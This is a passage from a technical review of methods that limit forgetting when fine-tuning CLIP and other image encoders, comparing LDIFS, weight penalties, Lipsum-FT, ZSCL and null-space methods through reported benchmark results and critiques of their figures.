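Plain fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs, lowered probe accuracy on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, by 8.39 points. The weight penalty reduced that drop to 1.20 points, while with LDIFS, the feature penalty, accuracy rose by 1.98 points. The LDIFS model did not get worse on any of the eight other datasets, and its accuracy on EuroSAT was only about half a point lower than with plain fine-tuning.

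Some of the difference between plain fine-tuning and LDIFS comes from how the classification layer is initialised. Without any penalty, starting the layer from a probe instead of class names cut the average loss after EuroSAT from 5.72 to 3.75 points. The penalty is responsible for most of the improvement, since the average change with LDIFS was +0.92 even when it started from class names, as plain fine-tuning did.

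The weight penalty, which uses no inputs, achieved almost nine tenths of LDIFS's improvement over plain fine-tuning on other datasets. Averaged over the ten tasks, the change on those datasets was −4.37 points with plain fine-tuning, +0.29 with the weight penalty and +0.86 with LDIFS. The weight penalty interfered more with learning the task, however. Its average task accuracy was 90.69%, against 91.66% for LDIFS and 91.90% for plain fine-tuning, and on traffic signs it was almost three points behind LDIFS.

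Averages over other datasets also mix forgetting with useful transfer. After fine-tuning on MNIST, the average change on other datasets was +2.64 points with LDIFS and +1.49 with the weight penalty, but the whole difference comes from SVHN, which also consists of digits. The LDIFS model gained 16.76 points on SVHN, and the weight-penalty model gained 7.51. On the seven datasets without digits, both methods averaged +0.63. In this case, LDIFS allowed more transfer between related tasks but gave no extra protection against forgetting. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, however, LDIFS did better than the weight penalty on all eight other datasets.

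A penalty on task data might fail because the task images are too narrow to test the features that matter elsewhere, or because the task requires the features to change a lot. MNIST and SVHN also help to separate these two explanations. MNIST images are very narrow, showing pale digits on a black background, but the original features already classified them with 98.65% accuracy, and LDIFS prevented any average loss. SVHN images are photographs, but the original features reached only 65.47%, training added more than 31 points, and the average loss under LDIFS was the largest of any task. The amount of new learning may therefore matter more than the narrowness of the images. This would fit the theoretical result that an output penalty on task data preserves old behaviour only as far as it holds back learning. However, this comparison covers only two tasks, and other differences between them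 could explain it.

The 80 models cover each combination of task and method only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. The entry for Cars is also uncertain. The changes Mukhoti and colleagues report for individual datasets average +0.15 for LDIFS, but they give −0.18 in their summary. Both figures are close to zero.

LDIFS can also be combined with weight averaging, which takes a point on the line between the old and new weights after training. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on five other datasets and chose the point by accuracy on the task. After training on SVHN, averaging changed the result from −10.98 to −7.20 for plain fine-tuning, from −2.13 to −0.23 for the weight penalty, and from −0.18 to +0.33 for LDIFS. The weight penalty with averaging, which needs no outside data or feature comparison, therefore did about as well as LDIFS alone. After training on EuroSAT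 it did worse, reaching +0.08 compared with +1.24 for LDIFS alone.

### Why the penalty covers five points

Earlier methods that use task data usually compare outputs or last-layer features. When Mukhoti and colleagues restricted LDIFS to the last layer and trained on EuroSAT, it preserved accuracy on other datasets much less well than the version that uses all five points. The feature distance over all five points also stayed higher, so constraining the last layer had not stopped features in earlier layers from changing.

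For example, suppose a network's first layer multiplies each of its two inputs by 1, its last layer adds the results, and every task input is (1, 1). The output on task inputs is then always 2. If training changes the multipliers to 1.5 and 0.5, that output is still 2, so a last-layer penalty is zero. But the output on the input (1, 0) has moved from 1 to 1.5. A first-layer penalty would detect the change from the task inputs alone, because that layer now produces (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), a squared distance of 0.5. Penalising several layers can therefore partly compensate for narrow data, because each task image is then used to check more of the network. It still cannot detect a change that doesn't affect any layer's output on the task images.

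A sequence of three tasks gave similar results. Mukhoti and colleagues trained CLIP on SVHN, then CIFAR-10, then RESISC45, and measured the average change on six datasets outside the sequence. Plain fine-tuning lost 5.08 points. Learning without Forgetting, which matches outputs on the new task's images, lost 4.20, and a method that matches last-layer features lost 3.76. LDIFS gained 0.10. In the same experiments, LDIFS also caused less forgetting than ZSCL, Zheng and colleagues' method, which uses outside images. Learning without Forgetting, last-layer matching and LDIFS all use task images, so their results differ because of what they compare and how strongly they penalise changes. A poor result for one of them is therefore weak evidence against using task data in general.

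### Larger encoders and other kinds of pre-training

Mukhoti and colleagues also fine-tuned eight other encoders on ImageNet and measured the average change in probe accuracy on DTD, EuroSAT, GTSRB, RESISC45 and SVHN. FLAVA, like CLIP, was trained on images and texts, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The table omits one of the eight, a CLIP encoder of an older design.

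| Encoder | Plain | Weight penalty | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | −2.92 | −0.74 | +0.16 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | −2.33 | −0.43 | +0.22 |
| FLAVA ViT-B/16 | −3.94 | −1.10 | +0.04 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | −2.71 | −0.66 | +0.06 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | −1.92 | −0.19 | +0.13 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | −5.10 | −3.03 | −0.94 |
| MAE ViT-L/16 | −4.26 | −1.82 | −0.12 |

The larger "L" models forgot less than the "B" models under every method shown. LDIFS removed the average loss for every model except the masked autoencoders, the smaller of which still lost almost a point. The two masked autoencoders had the smallest pre-training set, the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. Mukhoti and colleagues do not know whether the small dataset, the training method or something else made them more prone to forgetting.

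These experiments are less demanding than the ones on EuroSAT and SVHN. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photograph, so a penalty on its images covers far more of a network's behaviour than a penalty on SVHN's house numbers would. For narrow tasks, the published comparison of LDIFS with other penalties uses only ViT-B/32.

LDIFS does not appear to have been tested independently on newer or larger image encoders. The largest encoders in the table have roughly 300 million parameters. *Proxy-FDA* (Huang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) includes LDIFS as a baseline, but its ten-task figures for LDIFS come from the same encoder and match the original figures to two decimal places, so they do not look like a new replication. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) applies the penalty to language models.

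### What the claim about third-party data rests on

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that LDIFS can preserve a model's features on other data without third-party datasets. For direct evidence, they fine-tuned CLIP on EuroSAT with LDIFS and compared the old and new features on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. The distance between them was low on all three datasets, although the penalty had used none of their images. This comparison covers only one fine-tuning task, but the probe results on ten tasks add support by showing that accuracy was usually preserved too.

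These experiments compare the LDIFS penalty on task images with no penalty or with other kinds of penalty. None of the reported runs applies it to outside images, so the results show that task images can be enough to prevent a measured loss, but not that outside images would add nothing. With the penalty, average probe accuracy did not fall after fine-tuning on EuroSAT, so there was no average loss left to prevent. It did fall after fine-tuning on SVHN, with losses of 2.89 points on Cars and 2.73 on CIFAR-100.

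The closest test to one with outside data was joint training on the sequence from SVHN to RESISC45. At each step, Mukhoti and colleagues mixed in the full labelled training sets of the earlier tasks and used the plain classification loss. This kept accuracy on SVHN within 0.02 points of its earlier peak, compared with a 0.41-point loss under LDIFS. But on the six datasets outside the sequence, accuracy fell by 4.74 points on average, hardly less than under plain fine-tuning. Joint training included no feature penalty, so this test doesn't show how a penalty on the same old images would have performed.

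More recent evidence links drift on task images to forgetting elsewhere. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, trained 48 versions of ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT or on photographs of pets, at four learning rates. Half of the runs updated the whole encoder, and half used LoRA, which trains small additions to some of the weight matrices. Xia then compared the features before and after training on about 200 unlabelled task images, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA equals 1 if the two encoders produce the same pattern of similarities between the images, and falls as the patterns diverge.

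Ranking the models by CKA on the task images gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of zero-shot accuracy they kept on CIFAR-100 (rank correlation 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation was 0.95 in another 48 runs on textures and traffic signs, which Xia had set aside to test the finding. CKA after the first of six epochs (passes through the training data) predicted the final ranking just as well.

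This is encouraging for task data, because drift on the task images can indicate damage elsewhere. It does not establish that reducing this drift prevents the damage. Higher learning rates increase drift on every kind of image at once, which is enough to produce a strong correlation. A penalty acts specifically on the task images and may not reduce drift on other images by as much. Huang and colleagues found a mismatch of this sort after training on EuroSAT, where their method forgot less than LDIFS even though it moved individual features further.

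### The same model judged by class names

Mukhoti and colleagues prefer linear probe accuracy because it does not depend on whether the image encoder still matches the text encoder. They argue that a model has kept its knowledge of the classes if its features still separate them.

That is a reasonable test for someone who will train a new classifier on each later dataset, which for GTSRB means having 26,640 labelled images. Zero-shot accuracy matters more to someone who has no labelled images, does not know the categories in advance, or wants to search a photo collection with a written description.

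Mukhoti and colleagues publish both measures in an appendix, and after training on SVHN they differ widely. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Tested on | Plain: probe | Plain: zero-shot | LDIFS: probe | LDIFS: zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | −18.38 | −33.06 | −2.89 | −8.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | −14.41 | −42.24 | −1.86 | −6.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | −24.14 | −46.16 | −2.73 | −11.03 |
| DTD | −18.09 | −24.10 | +0.21 | −1.86 |
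| EuroSAT | −5.70 | −34.87 | −0.78 | −13.74 |
| GTSRB | +1.78 | −8.27 | +6.23 | +6.45 |
| MNIST | 0.00 | +38.35 | +0.49 | +19.55 |
| RESISC45 | −10.00 | −37.16 | −1.00 | −5.56 |
| Average | −11.12 | −23.44 | −0.29 | −2.72 |

The average probe loss of 0.29 points under LDIFS includes a gain of 6.23 points on GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset. Without GTSRB, the average loss is 1.22 points. The zero-shot average is even more misleading, because it includes a gain of 19.55 points on MNIST, the other digit dataset. On the remaining six datasets, LDIFS lost an average of 1.5 points by the probe and 8.0 points zero-shot.

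On EuroSAT, probe accuracy fell by less than one point, while zero-shot accuracy fell by 13.74 points. Plain fine-tuning on EuroSAT itself raised zero-shot accuracy by 52.37 points, so the original model's zero-shot accuracy was at most 47.6%, and the drop removed more than a quarter of it. A user who classified land from class names would notice this loss but would not see it in the probe results.

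LDIFS still lost far less than the alternatives by this measure. On CIFAR-100, plain fine-tuning lost 46.16 points and the weight penalty lost 30.95, compared with 11.03 for LDIFS. On EuroSAT, the weight penalty lost 27.78 points, twice as much as LDIFS. The advantage of comparing features rather than weights is much larger after SVHN when the models are judged by class names.

The gap between the two measures appears after some tasks but not others. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT with LDIFS, average accuracy rose by 1.32 points by the probe and 2.13 points zero-shot. Zero-shot accuracy fell only on Cars, by 1.08 points. Plain fine-tuning on EuroSAT lowered average zero-shot accuracy by 14.87 points. After fine-tuning on MNIST with LDIFS, probe accuracy on EuroSAT was almost unchanged (+0.02 points), but zero-shot accuracy fell by 12.63 points.

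The starting point of the classification layer can make a large difference to zero-shot accuracy. When LDIFS started with a layer built from class names instead of a probe, training on SVHN lowered zero-shot accuracy on EuroSAT by only 2.61 points, while the loss in probe accuracy was 0.78 in both cases. A layer built from class names helps keep the image encoder aligned with the text encoder, at least for the classes in the task. The loss on CIFAR-100, however, was slightly larger with the class-name start, at 12.88 points. The class-name start was clearly better on the fine-tuning task itself. After training on EuroSAT, zero-shot accuracy on that dataset rose by 52.15 points with the class-name start and by 17.02 with the probe.

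The design of the penalty may also contribute to the gap. All five comparison points come before the final projection that produces the vector CLIP compares with text, so LDIFS does not constrain that vector directly. CLIP computes the vector from the class token, which is only one of the 50 tokens in each comparison. If all tokens had the same length, turning the class token by 90 degrees at one point would add 10 × 2/50 = 0.4 to the loss, only about twice as much as turning the whole vector of tokens by eight degrees there. Mukhoti and colleagues do not report adding the final vector to the comparison, which would be a simple experiment.

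Losses of zero-shot accuracy may be easier to repair than losses of features. When a classifier that knows many classes is fine-tuned on only some of them, its accuracy on the rest drops drastically. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) confirm this in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, but argue that adjusting the scores can make the model usable again. Weight averaging can similarly help CLIP. In Xia's experiments, fully fine-tuned EuroSAT models kept 43.9% of their zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. Moving the weights halfway back to the original ones raised this to 90.8%, with 94.5% accuracy on EuroSAT.

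### Random text as reference data

Another approach is to protect the match between images and text during training. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) first measured how fine-tuning weakens this match. CLIP scores an image against a text by the inner product of their vectors. They scored images against 10,000 strings of eight random tokens from CLIP's vocabulary, before and after fine-tuning, and called the average squared change in the scores the energy gap. Across several fine-tuning methods, models with a larger gap kept less of their accuracy on images that differed in style from the training data.

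Their method, Lipsum-FT, penalises the gap directly. In each training step it draws $M$ random strings $t_1, \dots, t_M$ and scores the task images against them. If $F_\theta(x)$ is the image vector and $G(t)$ the text vector from the frozen text encoder, the penalty for an image is

$$R = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(G(t_m)^\top F_\theta(x) - G(t_m)^\top F_{\theta_0}(x)\Big)^2$$

Although the strings are meaningless, each one tests the image vector along a different direction. If $\Delta$ is the change in the image vector and $S_{\text{text}}$ is the average of $G(t)G(t)^\top$ over random strings, the expected penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top S_{\text{text}}\Delta$. This is a last-layer feature penalty that weights movement more heavily in directions where text vectors vary more, and does not penalize movement in directions where they do not vary. The images still come from the task,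 but the random text serves as reference data and, unlike outside images, does not have to be collected.

Nam and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on the photographs in DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes in several styles. They then tested it on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches.

| Method | Photographs (%) | Average of the four other styles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82.5 | 58.3 |
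| Plain fine-tuning | 88.5 | 54.7 |
| Weight penalty | 88.6 | 55.4 |
| Distillation on the task's classes | 88.6 | 56.3 |
| Lipsum-FT | 89.0 | 59.1 |

Lipsum-FT was the only method in the table that improved on the original model in both columns. The pattern was similar on ImageNet and four of its variants. Average accuracy on the variants was 59.3% before fine-tuning, 57.1% after plain fine-tuning and 62.7% with Lipsum-FT.

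An ablation suggests that the gain over the comparison method, CAR-FT, came mainly from the variety of the text. CAR-FT uses a fixed set of texts describing the context of a picture and applies a KL penalty to the resulting probabilities. Replacing the KL penalty with one on squared differences in scores raised accuracy on infographics from 43.3% to 44.5%. Using random text but keeping the KL penalty raised it to 45.8%, and making both changes raised it to 46.0%. Broader reference inputs therefore helped, even though the text was nonsense and the images stayed the same.

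Nam and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning on DomainNet photographs moved CLIP's features further on images in the dataset's other styles than on the training photographs. Kumar and colleagues had predicted the reverse and observed it in a different network. Measuring CLIP's drift on the task images can therefore understate its drift on other images, even those showing the same classes of object.

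Nam and colleagues' tests are closer to the fine-tuning task than Mukhoti and colleagues' are. A sketch of a dog is a new kind of image, but the model has just trained on its class and still uses the fine-tuned classification layer. Lipsum-FT's results are therefore weak evidence about whether random text would protect the recognition of traffic signs after training on satellite photographs. Nam and colleagues did not compare Lipsum-FT with LDIFS, so it is also unknown which method better preserves zero-shot accuracy on unrelated datasets.

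## CLIP trained on eleven tasks in sequence, with task data against reference data

Zheng and colleagues support the use of reference data with a larger test of zero-shot accuracy on unrelated datasets. They argue that the features of CLIP's varied pre-training images spread widely, whereas the images of any one task occupy a small part of the feature space. Matching the old model on task images therefore preserves only that part and lets the rest change. Their method, ZSCL (zero-shot continual learning), instead matches the old model on a reference dataset with varied content. The reference texts don't have to describe the reference images.

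### How ZSCL compares the two models

ZSCL trains both of CLIP's encoders, whereas LDIFS trains only the image encoder. At each step it takes $B$ reference images and $m$ reference texts and computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$. The softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities, then gives one distribution over the texts for each image and one over the images for each text:

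$$p_i = \text{softmax}(s_{i1}, \dots, s_{im}), \qquad q_j = \text{softmax}(s_{1j}, \dots, s_{Bj})$$

A frozen copy of the original CLIP, the teacher, computes the same probabilities. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}})$$

where $L_{\text{image}}$ is the average cross-entropy between the two models' $p_i$, and $L_{\text{text}}$ is the same for $q_j$. Zheng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and found that a large value hindered learning.

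Like other output penalties, this one does not penalise changes that leave the outputs unchanged, such as applying the same rotation to every image and text vector. A feature penalty would count that rotation as a large drift.

ZSCL also restrains the weights directly. It adds a weight penalty to the loss and keeps a running average of the weights, updated every 100 steps.

### Eleven tasks and the Transfer score

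To test the method, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark from eleven image datasets with 1,201 classes in total. They trained a CLIP ViT-B/16 on one dataset after another, in alphabetical order by dataset name: aircraft, everyday objects (Caltech101), CIFAR-100, textures, EuroSAT, flowers, food, MNIST, pets, cars and scenes (SUN397). They trained on each dataset for 1,000 steps, with 64 images per step. After each task, they tested the model on all eleven datasets by matching each image to one of its dataset's class names, giving a grid of 121 accuracies.

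Three scores summarise the grid. Transfer measures zero-shot accuracy on tasks the model has not yet trained on. For EuroSAT, the fifth task, it averages the accuracies measured after each of the first four tasks. Under ZSCL these were 49.2%, 50.4%, 50.1% and 51.7%, compared with 54.9% for the original CLIP. The overall Transfer score is the mean of these averages across the ten datasets after the first. Average is the mean accuracy over the whole grid, and Last is the final model's mean accuracy on all eleven datasets.

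The original CLIP scores 69.4 on Transfer and 65.3 on the other two metrics. Its Transfer score is higher only because Transfer leaves out the first dataset, aircraft, on which CLIP reaches 24.3%. Plain fine-tuning through the whole sequence lowered Transfer to 44.6 and raised Last to 77.3. A separate fine-tuned copy of CLIP for each dataset would average 89.2. Learning without Forgetting, which matches outputs on each new task's images, scored 56.9 on Transfer, so it prevented about half of the loss. Its Last score was 74.6, lower than with plain fine-tuning.

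### Outside images and outside text

Zheng and colleagues then separately varied the images and the texts in their penalty. The runs below use neither the weight penalty nor weight averaging. Conceptual Captions is a collection of captioned images from the web.

| Images in the penalty | Texts in the penalty | Transfer | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No penalty | 44.6 | 55.9 | 77.3 |
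| Current task | ImageNet class names | 56.7 | 66.5 | 80.2 |
| Flowers | ImageNet class names | 54.7 | 66.0 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet class names | 55.2 | 65.9 | 80.7 |
| Conceptual Captions | ImageNet class names | 57.2 | 68.5 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 56.8 | 69.2 | 83.0 |
| ImageNet | Current task's class names | 51.8 | 64.9 | 82.0 |
| ImageNet | Class names of all previous tasks | 54.0 | 70.2 | 83.7 |
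| ImageNet | 1,000 random sentences | 58.7 | 70.2 | 83.8 |
| ImageNet | 13,000 captions | 58.9 | 70.5 | 84.0 |

Replacing the task's images with ImageNet images hardly affected zero-shot accuracy on future tasks (56.7 against 56.8), whereas the coverage argument implies a clear gain. Accuracy was slightly lower with outside images from a single domain, such as flowers, than with the task's own images.

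Using ImageNet images in the penalty instead of the current task's images improved accuracy on tasks the model had already trained on. The Average score rose by 2.7 points while Transfer stayed the same. Since 66 of the 121 accuracies in the grid are for tasks already trained, the gain on those tasks must be about five points. Zheng and colleagues concluded that using the current task's images in the penalty hinders the learning of new tasks. A likely reason is that, on a task image, the classification loss pushes the outputs towards the new labels while the penalty pulls them back to the old answers. With outside images, the two losses apply to different inputs. The theory of output penalties on task data predicts the same conflict. However, the scores don't separate learning a task from remembering it later, so some of the five-point gain may come from better retention.

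Text from outside the current task, by contrast, clearly protected zero-shot accuracy. With ImageNet images in every run, Transfer was 51.8 with the current task's class names, 56.8 with ImageNet's and 58.7 with random sentences made from CLIP's vocabulary. One likely reason, which would also explain Nam and colleagues' success with random strings, is that each text constrains the image vector along a different direction. EuroSAT's ten class names give only nine independent differences in similarity, while the vector has 512 coordinates. Another reason is that ZSCL also trains the text encoder, and ten names of landscapes are a very narrow sample of what it can process. The coverage argument therefore holds for text, and the remedy is easy, since random sentences did about as well as real captions.

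Transfer was lower when the reference images came from fewer ImageNet classes. It was 56.8 with 1,000 classes, 56.7 with 100, 53.8 with 10 and 53.1 with one. Images from a single class still gave 8.5 of the 12.2 points that the full set gained over no penalty, which suggests that much of the protection comes through features that all images share. The task's own images gave higher Transfer than images from ten ImageNet classes, perhaps because nine of the eleven tasks have at least 37 classes each.

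Small differences in these results mean little. Transfer scores with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million reference images were 56.3, 57.8, 56.8 and 58.7, which suggests noise of about a point. The Average score of the main ImageNet run is also uncertain, because Zheng and colleagues give it as 69.2 in most places but 67.6 in the comparison of class counts, where Transfer and Last are unchanged. The lower figure would reduce the advantage of ImageNet images from 2.7 points to 1.1.

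No run combines the task's images with random sentences. That combination would need no outside images, and the results suggest its Transfer score would be close to the best in the table.

### Why an absolute feature distance did poorly

Zheng and colleagues also tried replacing the comparison of probabilities with an absolute feature distance. Transfer was 47.6, compared with 56.8 for the loss on probabilities and 44.6 for no penalty. At first sight, this counts against LDIFS, which also penalises a feature distance.

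A penalty on the distance an image vector moves can miss damaging changes. CLIP multiplies similarities by a scale, about 100 in the released models, before turning them into probabilities. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 with the correct class name and 0.23 with a wrong one. The scaled values are 25 and 23, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.88. If training swaps the two similarities, the wrong class gets 0.88 instead. When the two names' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.68, this swap requires the image vector to move by a squared distance of only 0.0025. The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is 1.52, about 600 times as large. At equal weights, a penalty on probabilities would therefore resist this change far more strongly than a penalty on distance.

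The other scores also suggest that the feature penalty was too weak. Its Last score was 77.1, almost the same as the 77.3 of plain fine-tuning, so it did little to prevent forgetting or limit learning. LDIFS is much stricter because it sums the distances at five points in the network and multiplies the penalty by 10. The figure of 47.6 is therefore weak evidence against LDIFS, especially as LDIFS preserves linear probe accuracy better than zero-shot accuracy.

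Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models*, found a smaller gap on the same benchmark. They used generated reference images and added a weight penalty to every run. Transfer was 64.0 with a feature distance and 68.9 with a loss on image–text similarities. They attribute the difference to the feature distance, which treats images and texts separately and ignores how well they match.

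### Which earlier model to imitate

In a sequence of tasks, the teacher can be the original CLIP or the model from just before the current task. Zheng and colleagues found that the original was better on every score. Transfer was 56.8 with the original against 53.9 with the previous model, and Last was 83.0 against 80.7. A model trained to match the previous model also picks up the drift that model already has, so small departures from the original can add up.

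Wu and colleagues found a trade-off instead. Using the original CLIP as the teacher gave slightly better Transfer (69.1 against 68.9), but using the latest model gave much better Last (85.0 against 80.1). The difference is probably due to their generated images, which include classes from earlier tasks, for which the original CLIP is a poor teacher. For instance, it recognises only 59.4% of MNIST digits, so imitating it on digits would undo what the model has learned. ImageNet photographs rarely cause this conflict. Wu and colleagues' weight penalty would also have kept the latest model close to the original, making the latest model less harmful to copy.

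### What the weight penalty added

After the distillation loss, the weight penalty, which needs no data, improved zero-shot accuracy the most. With captions as the reference text, ZSCL's distillation loss alone reached a Transfer score of 58.9. Adding the weight penalty raised Transfer to 67.6, close to the original CLIP's 69.4, and lowered the Last score only from 83.8 to 83.2. The full method, which also uses weight averaging, reached a Transfer score of 68.1. When Zheng and colleagues trained on the tasks in a different order, Transfer was 64.2, compared with 65.4 for the original CLIP.

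Wu and colleagues report that the weight penalty without distillation scored 61.0 on Transfer, 62.7 on Average and 75.9 on Last. It protected zero-shot accuracy slightly better than distillation on 100,000 outside images, but the model learned and retained the tasks much less well. Combining the two methods worked far better than using either alone.

Training on MNIST with ZSCL but without its weight penalty lowered zero-shot accuracy on cars from 51.7% to 24.4% and on pets from 83.3% to 50.4%, even though the reference set covered a wide range of photographs. With the weight penalty, accuracy fell only from 60.3% to 58.4% on cars and from 87.3% to 84.4% on pets. A varied reference set therefore did not guarantee protection when the new task's images looked very different from it.

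Much of this damage was reversible. Without the weight penalty, training on MNIST also lowered accuracy on flowers, an earlier task, from 96.1% to 66.3%. Accuracy then recovered to 87.5% after training on pets and to 92.4% after cars, with no further training on flowers. This recovery cannot have come from the teacher, the original CLIP, which recognises only 71.0% of the flowers. The network must have kept most of what it had learned, while training on MNIST temporarily disrupted the match between its image vectors and the class names. A linear probe would probably have shown a much smaller drop in accuracy after MNIST.

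Zheng and colleagues compared data sources only without the weight penalty, so their results don't show how much outside data adds when the penalty is used. Wu and colleagues, who used a weight penalty and their own losses, needed only 1,000 ImageNet images per task to reach a Transfer score of 69.0, higher than ZSCL achieved with 100,000. They did not try using the current task's images instead.

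### Does forgetting grow with the number of tasks?

On this benchmark, zero-shot accuracy depended more on the most recent task than on the number of tasks so far. Without the weight penalty, accuracy on cars fell from 64.7% to 42.4% after the first task, aircraft. It had risen to 51.7% after seven tasks, then dropped sharply after MNIST. With the weight penalty, it stayed between 58% and 62% throughout.

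In a different test, Zheng and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into groups of classes, trained on one group at a time, and had the final model choose among all 100 classes. Longer sequences of groups did more harm.

| Final accuracy (%) | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.9 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.2 | 43.1 | 18.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 48.0 | 40.6 | 32.9 |
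| ZSCL | 73.7 | 69.6 | 67.4 |

Distillation on task images did worse than plain fine-tuning over 10 steps and better over 50, but both times it left the model well below the original CLIP. ZSCL stayed above the original, though its advantage shrank from 7.7 points to 1.4. Longer sequences also have narrower tasks, so these results don't separate the effect of sequence length from that of task breadth. With 50 steps, each task contains only two classes, so the task data cover very little.

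### ZSCL against LDIFS

Mukhoti and colleagues later compared ZSCL with LDIFS on three sequences of three tasks. They measured the change in linear probe accuracy on six datasets outside each sequence, relative to the best accuracy any earlier model in the sequence had reached.

| Sequence | ZSCL | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 → RESISC45 | −2.80 | +0.10 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 → RESISC45 | −3.11 | −0.23 |
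| SVHN → Cars → RESISC45 | −2.80 | +0.23 |

LDIFS also preserved the first task better than ZSCL did. Accuracy on SVHN fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points under LDIFS and by 2.7 to 3.9 under ZSCL. The two methods learned the final task about equally well.

The size of ZSCL's loss is doubtful. The reported change should equal the final accuracy minus the best earlier accuracy, which cannot be lower than the original model's. On the six datasets outside the sequence with Cars, the original encoder averages 87.9%. LDIFS's figures imply a best earlier accuracy of 89.2%, which is possible, but ZSCL's imply 85.9%, which is too low. The sequence with CIFAR-100 has the same problem. Unless the averages cover different datasets, either ZSCL's final accuracy or its reported change must be wrong. If the accuracy is right, ZSCL lost at least 4.8 points in the sequence with Cars, instead of 2.8. LDIFS does better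 than ZSCL whichever figure is wrong.

This result is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' findings because the two papers measure different things. ZSCL is designed to preserve the match between images and text, which a linear probe does not measure. LDIFS can lose that match with little change in linear-probe accuracy, as it did on EuroSAT after training on SVHN. Comparing the two methods by zero-shot accuracy could therefore favour ZSCL, but neither paper does so.

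The methods also differ in what they constrain. LDIFS constrains features at five points inside the image encoder, while ZSCL's distillation loss constrains only the similarities between final vectors. Mukhoti and colleagues found that restricting LDIFS to the last layer made it much worse, so the choice of layers alone might account for its lead. Isolating the effect of the data would require running LDIFS on ImageNet images, or the full ZSCL, with its weight penalty, on task images.

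A three-task sequence is also not necessarily an easier test than the eleven-task benchmark. In their single-task experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues trained for 10 passes each through SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 15 through RESISC45. If they kept that schedule, the first sequence showed the model about 1.5 million images, compared with 704,000 in the eleven-task benchmark. ZSCL's settings suited short training on each task and may have been too weak for much longer training.

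### Moving task images towards old classes

He, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise between task data and reference data in *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation*. They fine-tuned CLIP with LoRA on CIFAR-100 in ten steps and found that images of old classes drifted most when they lay far from their own class name, towards the boundary with other classes. A penalty should therefore help most when applied to images near that boundary.

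For each old class, their method picks the five current-task images that most resemble it. It then moves each image's features towards the old class by changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice. The method stores the old classes' names and average features but none of their images. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when they applied the same distillation loss to different images.

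| Images in the penalty | Accuracy on each new task | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 77.0% |
| All current-task images | −2.8 | +1.5 |
| Current-task images most like old classes | −1.4 | +3.1 |
| The same images after alteration | −0.5 | +5.8 |
| Real images of old classes | −0.8 | +7.0 |

Ordinary images from the current task gave the least protection and held back learning the most, which supports the idea that the two losses conflict. Real images of the old classes protected those classes best, and general outside images did not work as well. In the same setting, ZSCL with 28,000 outside images changed new-task accuracy by −2.3 points and final accuracy by +1.9, hardly better than the results with the current task's images. This fits the theory that reference data are most reliable when they come from the distribution one wants to protect. However, the test covers classes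 the model learned during the sequence, not what CLIP learned in pre-training.

He and colleagues also penalised changes in the relations among the vectors of class names. Training on CIFAR-100 lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 64.4% to 62.4% without this text penalty, but raised it to 67.6% with the penalty. Drift in the text encoder therefore seems to be a substantial part of the problem when a method trains both encoders. In this case, applying the penalty to the task's own class names was enough to limit the drift.

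### Recent results without reference data

Several recent methods preserve zero-shot accuracy on the eleven-task benchmark without any reference data, mostly by restricting which weight changes are possible. Jo and Kim (2025), in *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models*, start each task by decomposing every weight matrix they adapt:

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

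The columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are output directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ give the strength with which $W$ maps one to the other. Let $V_n$ and $U_n$ contain only the directions with small singular values. Their method, NuSA-CL, allows only updates of the form

$$\Delta W = U_n M V_n^\top$$

and trains the small matrix $M$. An input that lies entirely in the strong directions has $V_n^\top x = 0$, so the update does not affect the layer's response to it. At the end of the task, the method adds the update to $W$ and repeats the decomposition for the next one.

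This protects other data only if the activations they produce lie mostly in the strong directions, and the weights alone cannot guarantee this. Jo and Kim acknowledge that their theoretical bound applies to parameters and does not fully bound changes in behaviour. In practice, the method worked about as well as ZSCL.

| Method | Reference data | Transfer | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
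| Weight penalty alone | None | 61.0 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| Plain LoRA | None | 63.9 | 70.1 | 79.9 |
| He and colleagues' method | None | 64.7 | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| NuSA-CL | None | 68.6 | 75.1 | 82.8 |
| ZSCL | 100,000 images and captions | 68.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 |

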